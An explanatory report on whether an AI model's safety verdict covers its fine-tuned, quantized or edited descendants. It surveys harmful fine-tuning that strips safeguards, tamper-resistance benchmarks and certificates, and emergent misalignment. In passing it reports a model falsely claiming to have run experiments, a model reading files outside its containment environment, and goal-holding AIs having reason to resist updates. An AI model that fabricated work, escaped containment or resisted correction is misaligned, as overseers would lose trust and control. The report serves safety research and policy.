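# Can a safety verdict on an AI model cover every model reachable from it?

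## Background: checkpoints, safety verdicts and how models are changed

A safety verdict is a conclusion that developers or outside evaluators draw after examining an AI model, such as that it behaves safely or that its goals are acceptable. They examine one exact version of the model. Anyone with a copy can then alter it, by training it a little further or by changing its numerical parameters directly, and the altered model may behave differently. Whether the old verdict still applies matters to companies that publish their models and to regulators who decide when a model needs re-examining. Most of the research concerns large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

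### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Two models with the same design differ only in their weights. The number of weights varies a lot between models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the average model downloaded in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had 20.8 billion weights, while the median had only about 406 million. Kimi K2, a popular Chinese model, has a trillion.

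Training sets the weights. The developer starts from random values, runs the model on a batch of examples and measures its error as a single number, the loss. For text, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Every weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the full list of weights after t updates and L is the loss on the current batch. The gradient ∇L has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The learning rate η is a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent. Developers use refinements of it, most of which rescale the gradient weight by weight, but the plain rule is enough to follow the later sections. A single update changes billions of weights, each by a tiny amount, and it works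 the same way whether the training examples are radiology reports or instructions for making explosives.

Developers train AI models in two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to respond in any particular way. Post-training uses far less computing power and turns the base model into something people can use. Part of it is ordinary gradient descent on a smaller, chosen dataset. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the training process rewards the ones that human raters prefer.

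Refusal comes from this second stage. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it does so fairly reliably. This training does not by itself remove what the model learned in pre-training, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the explanation in its weights.

### What a safety examination looks at

A checkpoint is one exact, saved set of a model's weights. Developers save many of them during training, and a copy with a single weight altered is already a different checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a safety verdict attaches to a checkpoint. Anthropic calls its checkpoints "snapshots", and its results come from the final snapshots unless it states otherwise. As part of the verdict, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment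 (the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) as low. It had earlier rated this risk as very low.

A verdict like this is based on three kinds of evidence. The most common is behavioural testing, in which evaluators give the model prepared situations and score what it does. In Anthropic's automated audit, another AI model ran about 4,100 investigations of each model, starting from roughly 2,100 written instructions.

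Red-teaming is a more hostile test, in which people or programs search for inputs that make the model misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that read the model's replies and adjust their strategy over several turns. If an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so the pass rate cannot rise as n grows. This is a demanding test, but it varies only the inputs and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

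The third kind, internal inspection, looks at activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers while it processes a text. Anthropic used a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In one coding session, the model had no means of running code but reported that its new strategy won decisively "in my runs". The descriptions at that point indicated that it had never run anything and was inventing the experiment. Anthropic states that all the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot, so applying the finding to the released model requires assuming that it carries over from one checkpoint to a later one. That assumption is probably fair for many traits, but it is needed even before any outsider changes the weights.

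Some traits do seem to persist. An outside partner found that final and near-final snapshots of Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment meant to contain them, and later that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed it. A verdict can therefore be incomplete even for the checkpoint it describes, and OpenAI warns that seeing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Any doubt about the original model also applies to altered versions of it.

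### The two numbers most experiments report

Experiments on altered models rarely repeat a full examination. They mostly measure how often the model gives harmful answers and how much general ability it has left.

The simplest version of the first measurement is a refusal rate. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) compares checkpoints of the same model by giving each one 100 harmful prompts. A second language model labelled each response, of up to 100 tokens (word fragments), as refusal or compliance. The compliance rate is the share of prompts the model complies with instead of refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports it for both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, because a good model should rarely comply with the former and often with the latter. Its automatic judge for harmful requests agreed with the correct label on 118 of 120 test responses.

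If a study only counts refusals, a model that agrees to help and then produces nonsense counts as compliant. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, instead gives each response a score between 0 and 1 that reflects whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. When a study uses such scores instead of a plain count, this report uses "harmfulness rate" to mean their average over a set of harmful prompts.

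Researchers call a model's general ability its utility and usually measure it with a standard language-model benchmark. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards survive deliberate changes, uses 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. It selects the attacks that most increase the StrongREJECT score while lowering the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the selected attacks produced models that scored as very harmful but had lost much of the competence that would make them dangerous.

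Both numbers are less reliable than they look in a results table. Hossain and colleagues found that rises in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.71 with rises in three other safety tests. These correlations are moderate, so a figure from one study does not convert reliably into a figure from another that used a different test. MMLU-Pro was a better stand-in for other measures of utility. When its score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell by as much in 79% to 89% of cases.

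### Ways to change a checkpoint

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. It uses the update rule above, with a new starting point and new examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, and someone with bad intentions might fine-tune the same model on answers to harmful requests, sometimes at very little cost.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way round this. A layer of the network stores its weights as a large table W, a matrix. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

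W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. The rank, 16, limits the patterns of change that BA can express but not the size of the change, and a small adapter can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. The user can keep A and B in a separate small file or add BA to W to get an ordinary checkpoint of the original size.

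Several other methods need no training. Weight editing means calculating a change to particular weights and applying it directly. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, or sets them to zero. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. People use quantization, pruning and merging mainly for convenience or performance, but these changes can still disturb a safeguard.

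In this report, a descendant is any model made by changing a given checkpoint in one of these ways, with or without training. The term excludes models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. The second model may gain much of the first one's ability, but its weights don't come from the first model. The term also excludes steering, which changes activations while the model runs but not the saved weights.

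Descendants are common. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of their examples, IBM's language model Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from it, five as fine-tunes and thirteen as quantized copies, and the rest descended from two of those fine-tunes. These counts include only relations that uploaders documented on one public site, so they leave out private copies.

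Altered copies also make up a good part of what people download. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that repackage other developers' models, largely so that they need less computing power, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. In their sample of heavily downloaded models, the share of downloads that went to quantized models rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Downloads are an imperfect proxy for use, and some repackaging changes only the file format. Still, a user who downloads a well-known model by name may well be running weights that its developer never tested.

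### Who can make the changes

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluation found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because the model has more than 3 million downloads a month and no one can reach the copies already on other people's machines.

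Openly releasing a model's weights also makes the safeguards outside the weights optional. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights but different safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous content and can block a request or pass it to another model. A company running its own model can require these safeguards, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, leaving only the safety that training put into the weights.

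Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. But once one capable team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, people with no skill can download it. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess a range of possible downstream variants before release, instead of just one system, as is usual.

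Closed models change too, though fewer people can change them. Their developers keep updating them, and OpenAI cautions that the scores it published at a model's launch may differ from those of later versions. Many developers also sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer sends training examples and the company runs the training and keeps the weights. The company can screen the examples and withdraw the resulting model, which is an advantage over open release. However, Hossain and colleagues describe training data that people have crafted to get past such screening and still produce a harmful model.

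They also observe that researchers often evaluate safety only on the original model. That model is a point in a space with one dimension for every weight, which means billions of dimensions for a typical large model. Every fine-tuned, edited or quantized copy is another point in the same space or very near it. Some of these copies are so close to the original that no test could tell them apart, while others have lost the safeguards that led to its good verdict. The question is whether a verdict on the original has to hold for every model that someone could reach from it with a given amount of effort, and how anyone could establish that it does.

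## Does the verdict belong to one checkpoint or to everything made from it?

People who write about AI safety and policy disagree about how much a safety verdict covers. Some hold the checkpoint view, that a verdict describes one checkpoint and anyone who changes the model is responsible for the result. Others hold the descendants view, that a developer who publishes weights has to judge the models people will foreseeably make from them. A third option, the conditional view, is to issue the verdict with a list of changes that would void it.

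### The checkpoint view

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, defends something close to the checkpoint view in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He argues that whoever controls a choice should answer for it. A company that hosts a closed model controls nearly everything about it. Open weights divide that control among the organisation that trains, tests and releases the model, the site that distributes it, such as Hugging Face, any team that fine-tunes it, and the product builder who decides which data and tools it can reach. Buytaert compares this with Drupal, where the owner of a fraudulent website is responsible for it, while the project answers for how it handles security flaws in its own code. By the same reasoning, a model's developer is responsible to the public for properly testing what it releases, and a team that fine-tunes the model is responsible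 for testing the new version.

Zhang's legal argument in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* supports the same conclusion. Existing liability rules treat fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang argues that it changes the model's behavioural limits and risks, so it should carry its own liability. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4% of the top 500 models have permissive open-source licences, mostly Apache 2.0 and MIT. Both licences already disclaim the original developer's liability while letting people modify the work freely.

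The checkpoint view is attractive mainly because it claims no more than the evidence supports. It has a problem when a developer changes its own model. The rule about responsibility still works, since the same company is responsible for both versions, but the verdict lapses at every update. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, whatever it had established about the old version did not protect users of the new one.

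Even a short training run can make an acceptable model unacceptable, so two checkpoints from the same run can deserve opposite verdicts. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 open-source models did this consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The researchers examined checkpoints saved during training and found that models mastered the coding task before they became misaligned. In some cases they could keep an aligned model only by stopping at 75% to 87% of full progress on the task.

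On the checkpoint view, a safety verdict covers only the model that was examined, so a developer has to examine every new version. In practice, developers assume that small changes don't matter. Anyone who applies Anthropic's findings about an early snapshot to the model it released has to make the same assumption. The checkpoint view gives no grounds for extending a verdict in this way to models made from the one examined.

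*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* points out that outside modifiers can undo safety features and so make rules for the original developer ineffective, but these modifiers are also numerous and diverse. Holding each of them responsible is fair in principle but may achieve little if the harm is severe and the culprit is anonymous. Buytaert makes an exception for such cases. He writes that if a model made mass-casualty harm much easier, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would let a government block publication if release would make such harm much easier than existing tools do and blocking it would reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had reached that threshold. But testing only the released checkpoint cannot show whether release would make such harm much easier, because the people he is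 worried about would change the model.

### The descendants view

Tse and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues, start from that loss of control. Tse and colleagues describe the variants that developers should assess as a distribution. They would judge an open model by the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning. They would allow a full open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the original, uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Toh and Jain (2026), who want access to AI to narrow as its capability rises, give the basic reason in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. A model that passes its evaluation can have descendants that would fail it, and nobody has to evaluate those before people use them.

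Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models did not cover altered versions. The only exception they knew of was gpt-oss. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned a copy of it for harmful purposes before release.

The word "distribution" suggests more than the available methods provide. A distribution would give each possible descendant a probability, and a developer could then add up the expected harm:

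expected harm = Σ p(d) × h(d)

Here d runs over the descendants, p(d) is the probability that someone makes and uses d, and h(d) is the harm that would follow. Nobody knows these probabilities. In practice, Tse and colleagues recommend searching for the worst case, the largest h(d) that a capable attacker could reach, and comparing it with tools that people already have.

A model's typical descendant can be safe even if its worst one is dangerous. Suppose that 9,999 of its 10,000 descendants are harmless translation tools and one has lost its safeguards. Once somebody republishes that one, anyone can get it, so the number of people able to make a dangerous descendant is a poor guide to the number who will run one.

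A worst case also needs a limit on effort, because without one every model fails. With enough effort, someone could replace all of a model's weights with those of a more dangerous model of the same design. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this difficult enough.

This might seem to make safety depend on the world's attackers instead of the model. Tse and colleagues come close to saying so. Their risk threshold depends on the setting in which people use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the damage. They accept that the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. A verdict could then change even if the weights stay the same.

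*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model's safety depends on how it is used. Its best example is the phishing email, which is usually an ordinary, polite message. The malicious part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. The paper limits the argument mainly to misuse and allows exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgment.

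The descendants view can survive the objection if we separate how much work it takes to turn a checkpoint into one that gives detailed weapons advice, which depends on the checkpoint and the methods people know, from whether anyone will do that work, which depends on the world. Similarly, testers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a given set of tools, and the rating is the same in a quiet town and a violent one. A safe's rating goes out of date when better tools appear, and a model's rating would too, probably much faster.

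### The conditional view

Few people defend the conditional view outright, but parts of it already exist. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe how traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this is the operational design domain, a stated set of road layouts, speed limits and weather. An assessment for dry motorways does not cover snow. They observe that work on the safety of large language models typically considers the model apart from any specific application. A conditional verdict would apply the engineers' approach to modifications by listing the changes under which it holds.

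Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected parts of a model whenever there is a material change in its training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. This is a sensible checklist, but it leaves developers to decide what counts as material, so a developer who wrongly thinks a change is trivial won't run the test that would reveal the mistake.

Conditions about the weights themselves can be more exact. One theorem in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) concerns fine-tuning that keeps the new weights θ within a distance ε of the aligned model's weights θₛ, so that ‖θ − θₛ‖ ≤ ε. It assumes that the model's loss on safety data cannot change faster than some rate L anywhere in that region. A bound follows:

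safety loss at θ ≤ safety loss at θₛ + L × ε

If the original's loss is 0.10, L is 2 and ε is 0.05, then no model in the region has a loss above 0.20. Anyone with both sets of weights can check the distance by subtracting one from the other. The theorem assumes L, which is much harder to check because it has to hold in every direction across billions of dimensions. If L is large, the region may be too small to include any fine-tuned model that people would want. The loss is also an average, so it can be low even if the model occasionally gives a very dangerous answer.

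Conditions about training have the reverse problem. A hospital would understand "up to 500 updates on radiology reports," but nobody can confirm it by looking at the finished weights. Casper and colleagues describe proof-of-training methods, which may eventually help by using cryptographic records to show that a model went through a stated process. Even a verifiable condition could be too loose. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that common, harmless datasets can weaken safety training, so excluding only harmful examples would not be enough.

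Developers can therefore write conditions that other people can check, but the conditions will either cover few changes or depend on an unproved assumption. They also help only users who intend to respect them, such as a hospital, because an attacker will ignore them. A developer who publishes weights therefore needs a conditional verdict for its honest users and a worst-case estimate for everyone else. The checkpoint view is the special case in which the conditions permit no changes.

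### The Open-Weight Paradox

Most of this debate is about published weights, which Gomes (2026) considers a mistake in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The usual case for restricting open weights is that anyone can fine-tune away the safeguards. But researchers have done the same to closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell, in one case with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Gomes argues that restricting weights closes one route but leaves the underlying weakness in place. It may also push users towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and other options with less oversight.

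Technology companies have made a related argument. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which 235 companies signed, warns that closed models can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

The evidence for displacement is thinner than the evidence about fine-tuning. Gomes relies heavily on chip export controls, including a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. People clearly evade hardware controls, but it is only a reasonable guess that limits on weights would drive users underground in the same way.

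Toh and Jain make the main reply, that a closed service has the same weakness but its provider has more ways to respond. The provider can screen training data, choose which training methods to offer, test each customer's model before anyone runs it, and withdraw bad models. Customers can therefore reach fewer models from the original, and the provider holds all of them. It is less clear how well providers use this advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that there was no reliable evidence on how well monitoring worked, because developers disclosed so little.

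Gomes proposes building part of the solution into AI chips, so that any training run above a set amount of computing power leaves a signed record. But he also stresses that removing safeguards takes negligible computing power, so the runs that worry him most would leave no record unless the threshold were extremely low.

He is right, though, that descendants still matter when the weights are closed. Anthropic took a compatible position in July 2026, when it denied wanting a ban on open-weight models and called for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

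### Misuse safeguards and the model's own goals

"The model stays safe after modification" can mean that outsiders cannot remove a safeguard against misuse. A criminal who downloads the model, for instance, could not get it to explain how to build a bomb. It can also mean that the model's own goals stay acceptable under further training, so that a coding assistant doesn't start deceiving its users after its developer teaches it a new skill. In this second case, the danger comes from the model itself rather than from a person using it as a tool, and often nobody intended it.

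Nearly all research on tamper resistance tests the claim about misuse. The defences that Casper and colleagues survey are meant to make models refuse harmful requests or lack harmful knowledge, and the attacks are meant to get the harmful answers back. TAMPERBENCH selects attacks by how much they raise the harmfulness score. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control from their risk analysis, saying there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

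A model can be safe as it stands and still become misaligned with further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-4o with a "helpful-only" version that OpenAI never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before any further training, the helpful-only model gave some bad answers in a few narrow areas but showed no general misalignment. After fine-tuning on incorrect data, both versions became misaligned to a similar degree, so refusal training had given the ordinary model no meaningful protection against general misalignment.

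Only a few experiments directly test whether good behaviour lasts through further training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model reinforcement learning in which 5% of the data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned both this model and a copy from before the reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On one health test, the trained model's score fell by 0.31 and the earlier copy's by 0.35. The difference was much larger on a general misalignment test, where the trained model's score fell by 0.08 and the earlier copy's by 0.36. This is encouraging, but Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a large amount of reinforcement learning of any kind might have entrenched the behaviour.

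Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter, a set of egalitarian rules for choosing which ship to send on a trading voyage. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%.

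In conversation, the two versions knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at roughly equal rates, so an evaluator who only asked about their values would have given both the same verdict. The setting is artificial, and the model had learned its motive from documents instead of the full training a company would use. Even so, a small part of one dataset was enough to change which motive governed its choices.

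Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested a fuller method, training a small model in several stages to follow a written set of principles. Later reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking those principles still taught the model to break them, though it took longer in one of two settings. Some effects of the earlier training survived, including a lower tendency to cheat on tasks unlike those in the later training. Other studies they review also found mixed results.

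Research on misuse safeguards is useful here mainly for its methods. A researcher can take a checkpoint, train it within a stated budget and examine it again, using broader tests of conduct instead of the refusal test. The reasons those safeguards fail may also apply. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and that fine-tuned models drift back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training. If post-training also instils a model's goals, those goals could be just as shallow, although most of this evidence concerns refusal.

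Successes carry over much less well. A model that knows nothing about pathogens is less useful to a bioterrorist, but it may still deceive its users. The amount of training also differs. Casper and colleagues report that the best tamper resistance outside testers have confirmed lasts around several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. A developer that keeps training its own model may run far more steps, and a claim about the model's goals would have to hold through all of them.

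Resistance to change is also less clearly desirable when it protects goals. Hudson (2025) observes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further updates. Developers instead want a corrigible model, one that accepts corrections through the proper channels. A model whose goals survived every attempt to alter them would be excellent if the original verdict was right and very bad if it was wrong. Making a misuse safeguard resistant to change carries less of this risk, because overly stubborn refusals mostly make the model less useful.

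### Training processes and lineages

A company could attach a safety verdict to its training process instead of one checkpoint, claiming that its method reliably produces well-behaved models, including future versions. The results above suggest that such a claim would have to describe the training in detail. Baines and colleagues got opposite behaviour from recipes that differed in 164 examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that cutting the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of its earlier value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. A verdict on "fine-tuning with this dataset" that was true at one of these learning rates would have been largely false at the other.

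A lineage, meaning a checkpoint and everything descended from it, is even harder to judge as a unit. Toh and Jain expect the gap between what evaluators tested and what people use to widen with each generation, and the members of a large lineage may have little in common beyond their starting weights. Knowing the lineage still helps in tracing problems. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the many products built on it, and that fixes reach those products only if their builders adopt them. A bad verdict on an ancestor is therefore a good reason to suspect its descendants, but a good verdict is much weaker evidence about them, because any modifier can make it false by breaking a single safeguard.

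## How the set of reachable models can be defined

A verdict that covers every model reachable from a checkpoint needs a limit on the effort used to modify that checkpoint. Without a limit, someone could overwrite all the weights, so every checkpoint would be reachable from every other, and the safest model would have the same reachable set as the most dangerous one.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines the reachable models by the number of training steps needed to reach them. Let f(θₜ) be a model's harmfulness after an attacker has trained it for t steps, and let φ be the most harmfulness the defender will accept. A model has strong resistance if f(θₜ) ≤ φ for every t. It has weak resistance if this holds for every t up to some number T, and the defender tries to make T steps of training too expensive for the attacker. The paper's main idea for strong resistance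 is cryptography that stops people from changing the weights without permission. A model locked in that way would hardly be open-weight, so practical work focuses on weak resistance.

The paper also assumes that the attacker cannot afford to train a capable model from scratch. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and also excludes attackers who could distil the model. Someone who can build the dangerous model alone does not need this checkpoint, so a verdict on it has little bearing on what they do.

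### Cheaper than what?

The same reasoning suggests a relative measure, namely how much cheaper the harmful model is to make from this checkpoint than from anything else the attacker could use. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, write the saving as

saving = C(θʳ, p) − C(θ, p)

where C is the cost of reaching performance p on the harmful task, θ is the released checkpoint and θʳ is a model with random weights. They want the saving to be zero or less, so that an attacker would rather start from scratch. For attackers who are short of data, they fix the number of examples instead and compare how well each starting point performs after training on them. Their own experiment tested only this data version, on a very small model.

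A real attacker, though, would start from the best model already available rather than from random weights. Using that model as the baseline is closer to the comparison with existing tools that Tse and colleagues recommend. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the choice of baseline matters a lot. BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, was trained to sort news stories into four topics, then scrubbed of its ability to recognise two of them. Relearning those two topics, which stand in for a harmful skill, took the scrubbed model about 252 updates. A model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000, while an ordinary BERT-Tiny that had never seen the news data needed only about 75.

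So the scrubbed model saves an attacker more than 700 updates compared with starting from scratch, but costs them about 180 more than starting from the ordinary model. On the second comparison its release adds nothing. (The ordinary model was also far worse at the other two topics, so the two aren't equally useful to somebody who wants all four.)

A relative measure also has a weakness, because its baseline moves. Suppose every new model makes a harmful task 10% cheaper than the best model already public. Each release looks nearly harmless compared with the last, but after ten releases the task costs about 35% of what it did originally. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up across releases, so a developer should probably keep a fixed baseline as well.

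### Candidate sets

The easiest set to define is a ball, which contains all weights within a distance r of the released checkpoint θ₀. The theorem in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs* covers this kind of region. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a ball to certify that a model keeps its abilities under small updates. If no update moves the weights by more than s, then t updates move them by at most s × t, so the ball contains every training run of up to r/s updates from θ₀. But an attacker has no reason to stay within the ball.

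A limit on the number of altered training examples suits a company that runs the fine-tuning itself. The company fixes the training recipe, and the set contains every model the recipe would produce with at most k examples changed. Baines and colleagues changed 164 of 8,192 examples in the charter experiment. There are more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose which 164 to change, even without counting the possible replacements, so nobody can cover this set by testing. The limit is also of little use for an open-weight model, because an outsider can choose any recipe.

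Most studies of tamper resistance count updates instead. Updates are easy to count, but the work in each one varies, since it may use 4 examples or 64. Casper and colleagues also point out that when a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, it may have withstood only minutes of training costing tens of dollars.

Computing power and money are closer to what really limits people, and some legal rules for modified models count compute too. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of actor, which could serve as a scale of budgets:

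- ordinary users, who run published models and bypass tools without changing any weights
- skilled developers, who have one machine and publicly available fine-tuning and editing tools
- professional teams, who can fine-tune a whole model
- well-resourced actors, whose data, money and computing power are comparable to a developer's

A budget in money also has to include the cost of searching for an attack that works. TAMPERBENCH tries 40 training configurations for each attack on each model. If each one ran for 500 updates, the attacker would pay for 20,000 updates to find the best 500-update attack. Prices also fall over time, so a limit in dollars should state the date of the prices it uses.

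The last candidate is a list of permitted operations, such as quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. If the list permits only conversion to three standard quantized formats, the developer can test all three resulting models. If the list includes fine-tuning, it also needs one of the other budgets to limit how much is allowed. A list can also leave out operations an attacker would use. The *Immunization* framework, for example, covers only supervised fine-tuning, which excludes direct weight edits and reinforcement learning.

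### A descendant has to keep its ability

All of these sets can contain broken models, so most definitions also need the limit on lost ability that TAMPERBENCH applies to its attacks:

U(θ) ≥ (1 − δ) × U(θ₀)

The set of reachable models can be limited to those whose score on a test of general ability, U, falls by no more than δ, which is 10% in TAMPERBENCH. When Hossain and colleagues removed this limit, full fine-tuning lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, from 59% to 18%.

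Developers have to justify the value of δ because the condition removes models from the reachable set, which makes a good verdict easier to get. The removed models may still be useful to an attacker who wants help with one weapon, even if they are worse at mathematics. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed δ to 20%, the worst harmfulness they found increased, most noticeably for two smaller Qwen models.

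The starting score also matters. One published defence left a Llama model with about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. A threshold 10% below 0.18 is very low, and a model in that state has little ability left to protect. The *Immunization* paper addresses this with a separate stability condition, which requires the defended model to perform about as well as the undefended one on harmless tasks.

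### Hitting time and certificates

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give the budget in updates an exact form. An attack A specifies which weights to train, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates), the step size and the random order of examples. The attacker has a dataset D, and L_D is the model's average loss on it. The hitting time of the attack is

τ(θ; A) = the smallest t for which the expected value of L_D(θₜ) is at most ε

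The expected value is an average over the attack's randomness. If the loss never gets down to ε, the hitting time is infinite. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, the threshold also included accuracy, so the model had to get 75% of the relearned topics right with a loss of at most 0.5. The definition uses loss on the attacker's data because that is what training lowers, so this loss is only a stand-in for harm.

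A certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time that someone calculates from a property of the released model. Call that property γ(θ), and let B be the formula that turns it into a number of updates. For a family of attacks 𝔄, the certificate has to satisfy

B(γ(θ)) ≤ the smallest τ(θ; A) among all attacks A in 𝔄

A certificate is attack-relative if the family contains a single attack, and robust if it contains many, because it must then hold against all of them. If three attacks need 900, 400 and 35 updates, "at least 900 updates" is a correct certificate against the first alone, but a robust certificate over all three cannot exceed 35. Adding an attack to the family can lower this limit but never raise it. A certificate of one update adds no information, because a model that starts above the threshold always needs at least one.

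A defender needs a guarantee that training will take at least a certain number of steps, but theorems about training often give only an upper limit. Classical results guarantee that gradient descent will finish within some number of steps, given assumptions about how the loss curves. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, gives an upper bound on relearning time, and only for a loss shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a language model does not have that shape.

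### For all, with high probability, for the attacks tried

A certificate that holds "for all" models in a set covers the worst one, including models nobody has thought of making. A claim that holds "with high probability" needs more care, because its strength depends on where the randomness comes from. If a fine-tuning procedure produces an unsafe model in 1% of runs, a developer who runs it once, for honest reasons, has a 99% chance of avoiding that result. An attacker can run it 100 times with different random orders of the data, and the chance of at least one unsafe model is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the randomness instead comes from the calculation of the certificate, the attacker cannot redraw it, and a small probability of error is much more reassuring. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues ask that a certificate for a randomly produced release make clear whether it holds for every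 release, on average or with a stated probability.

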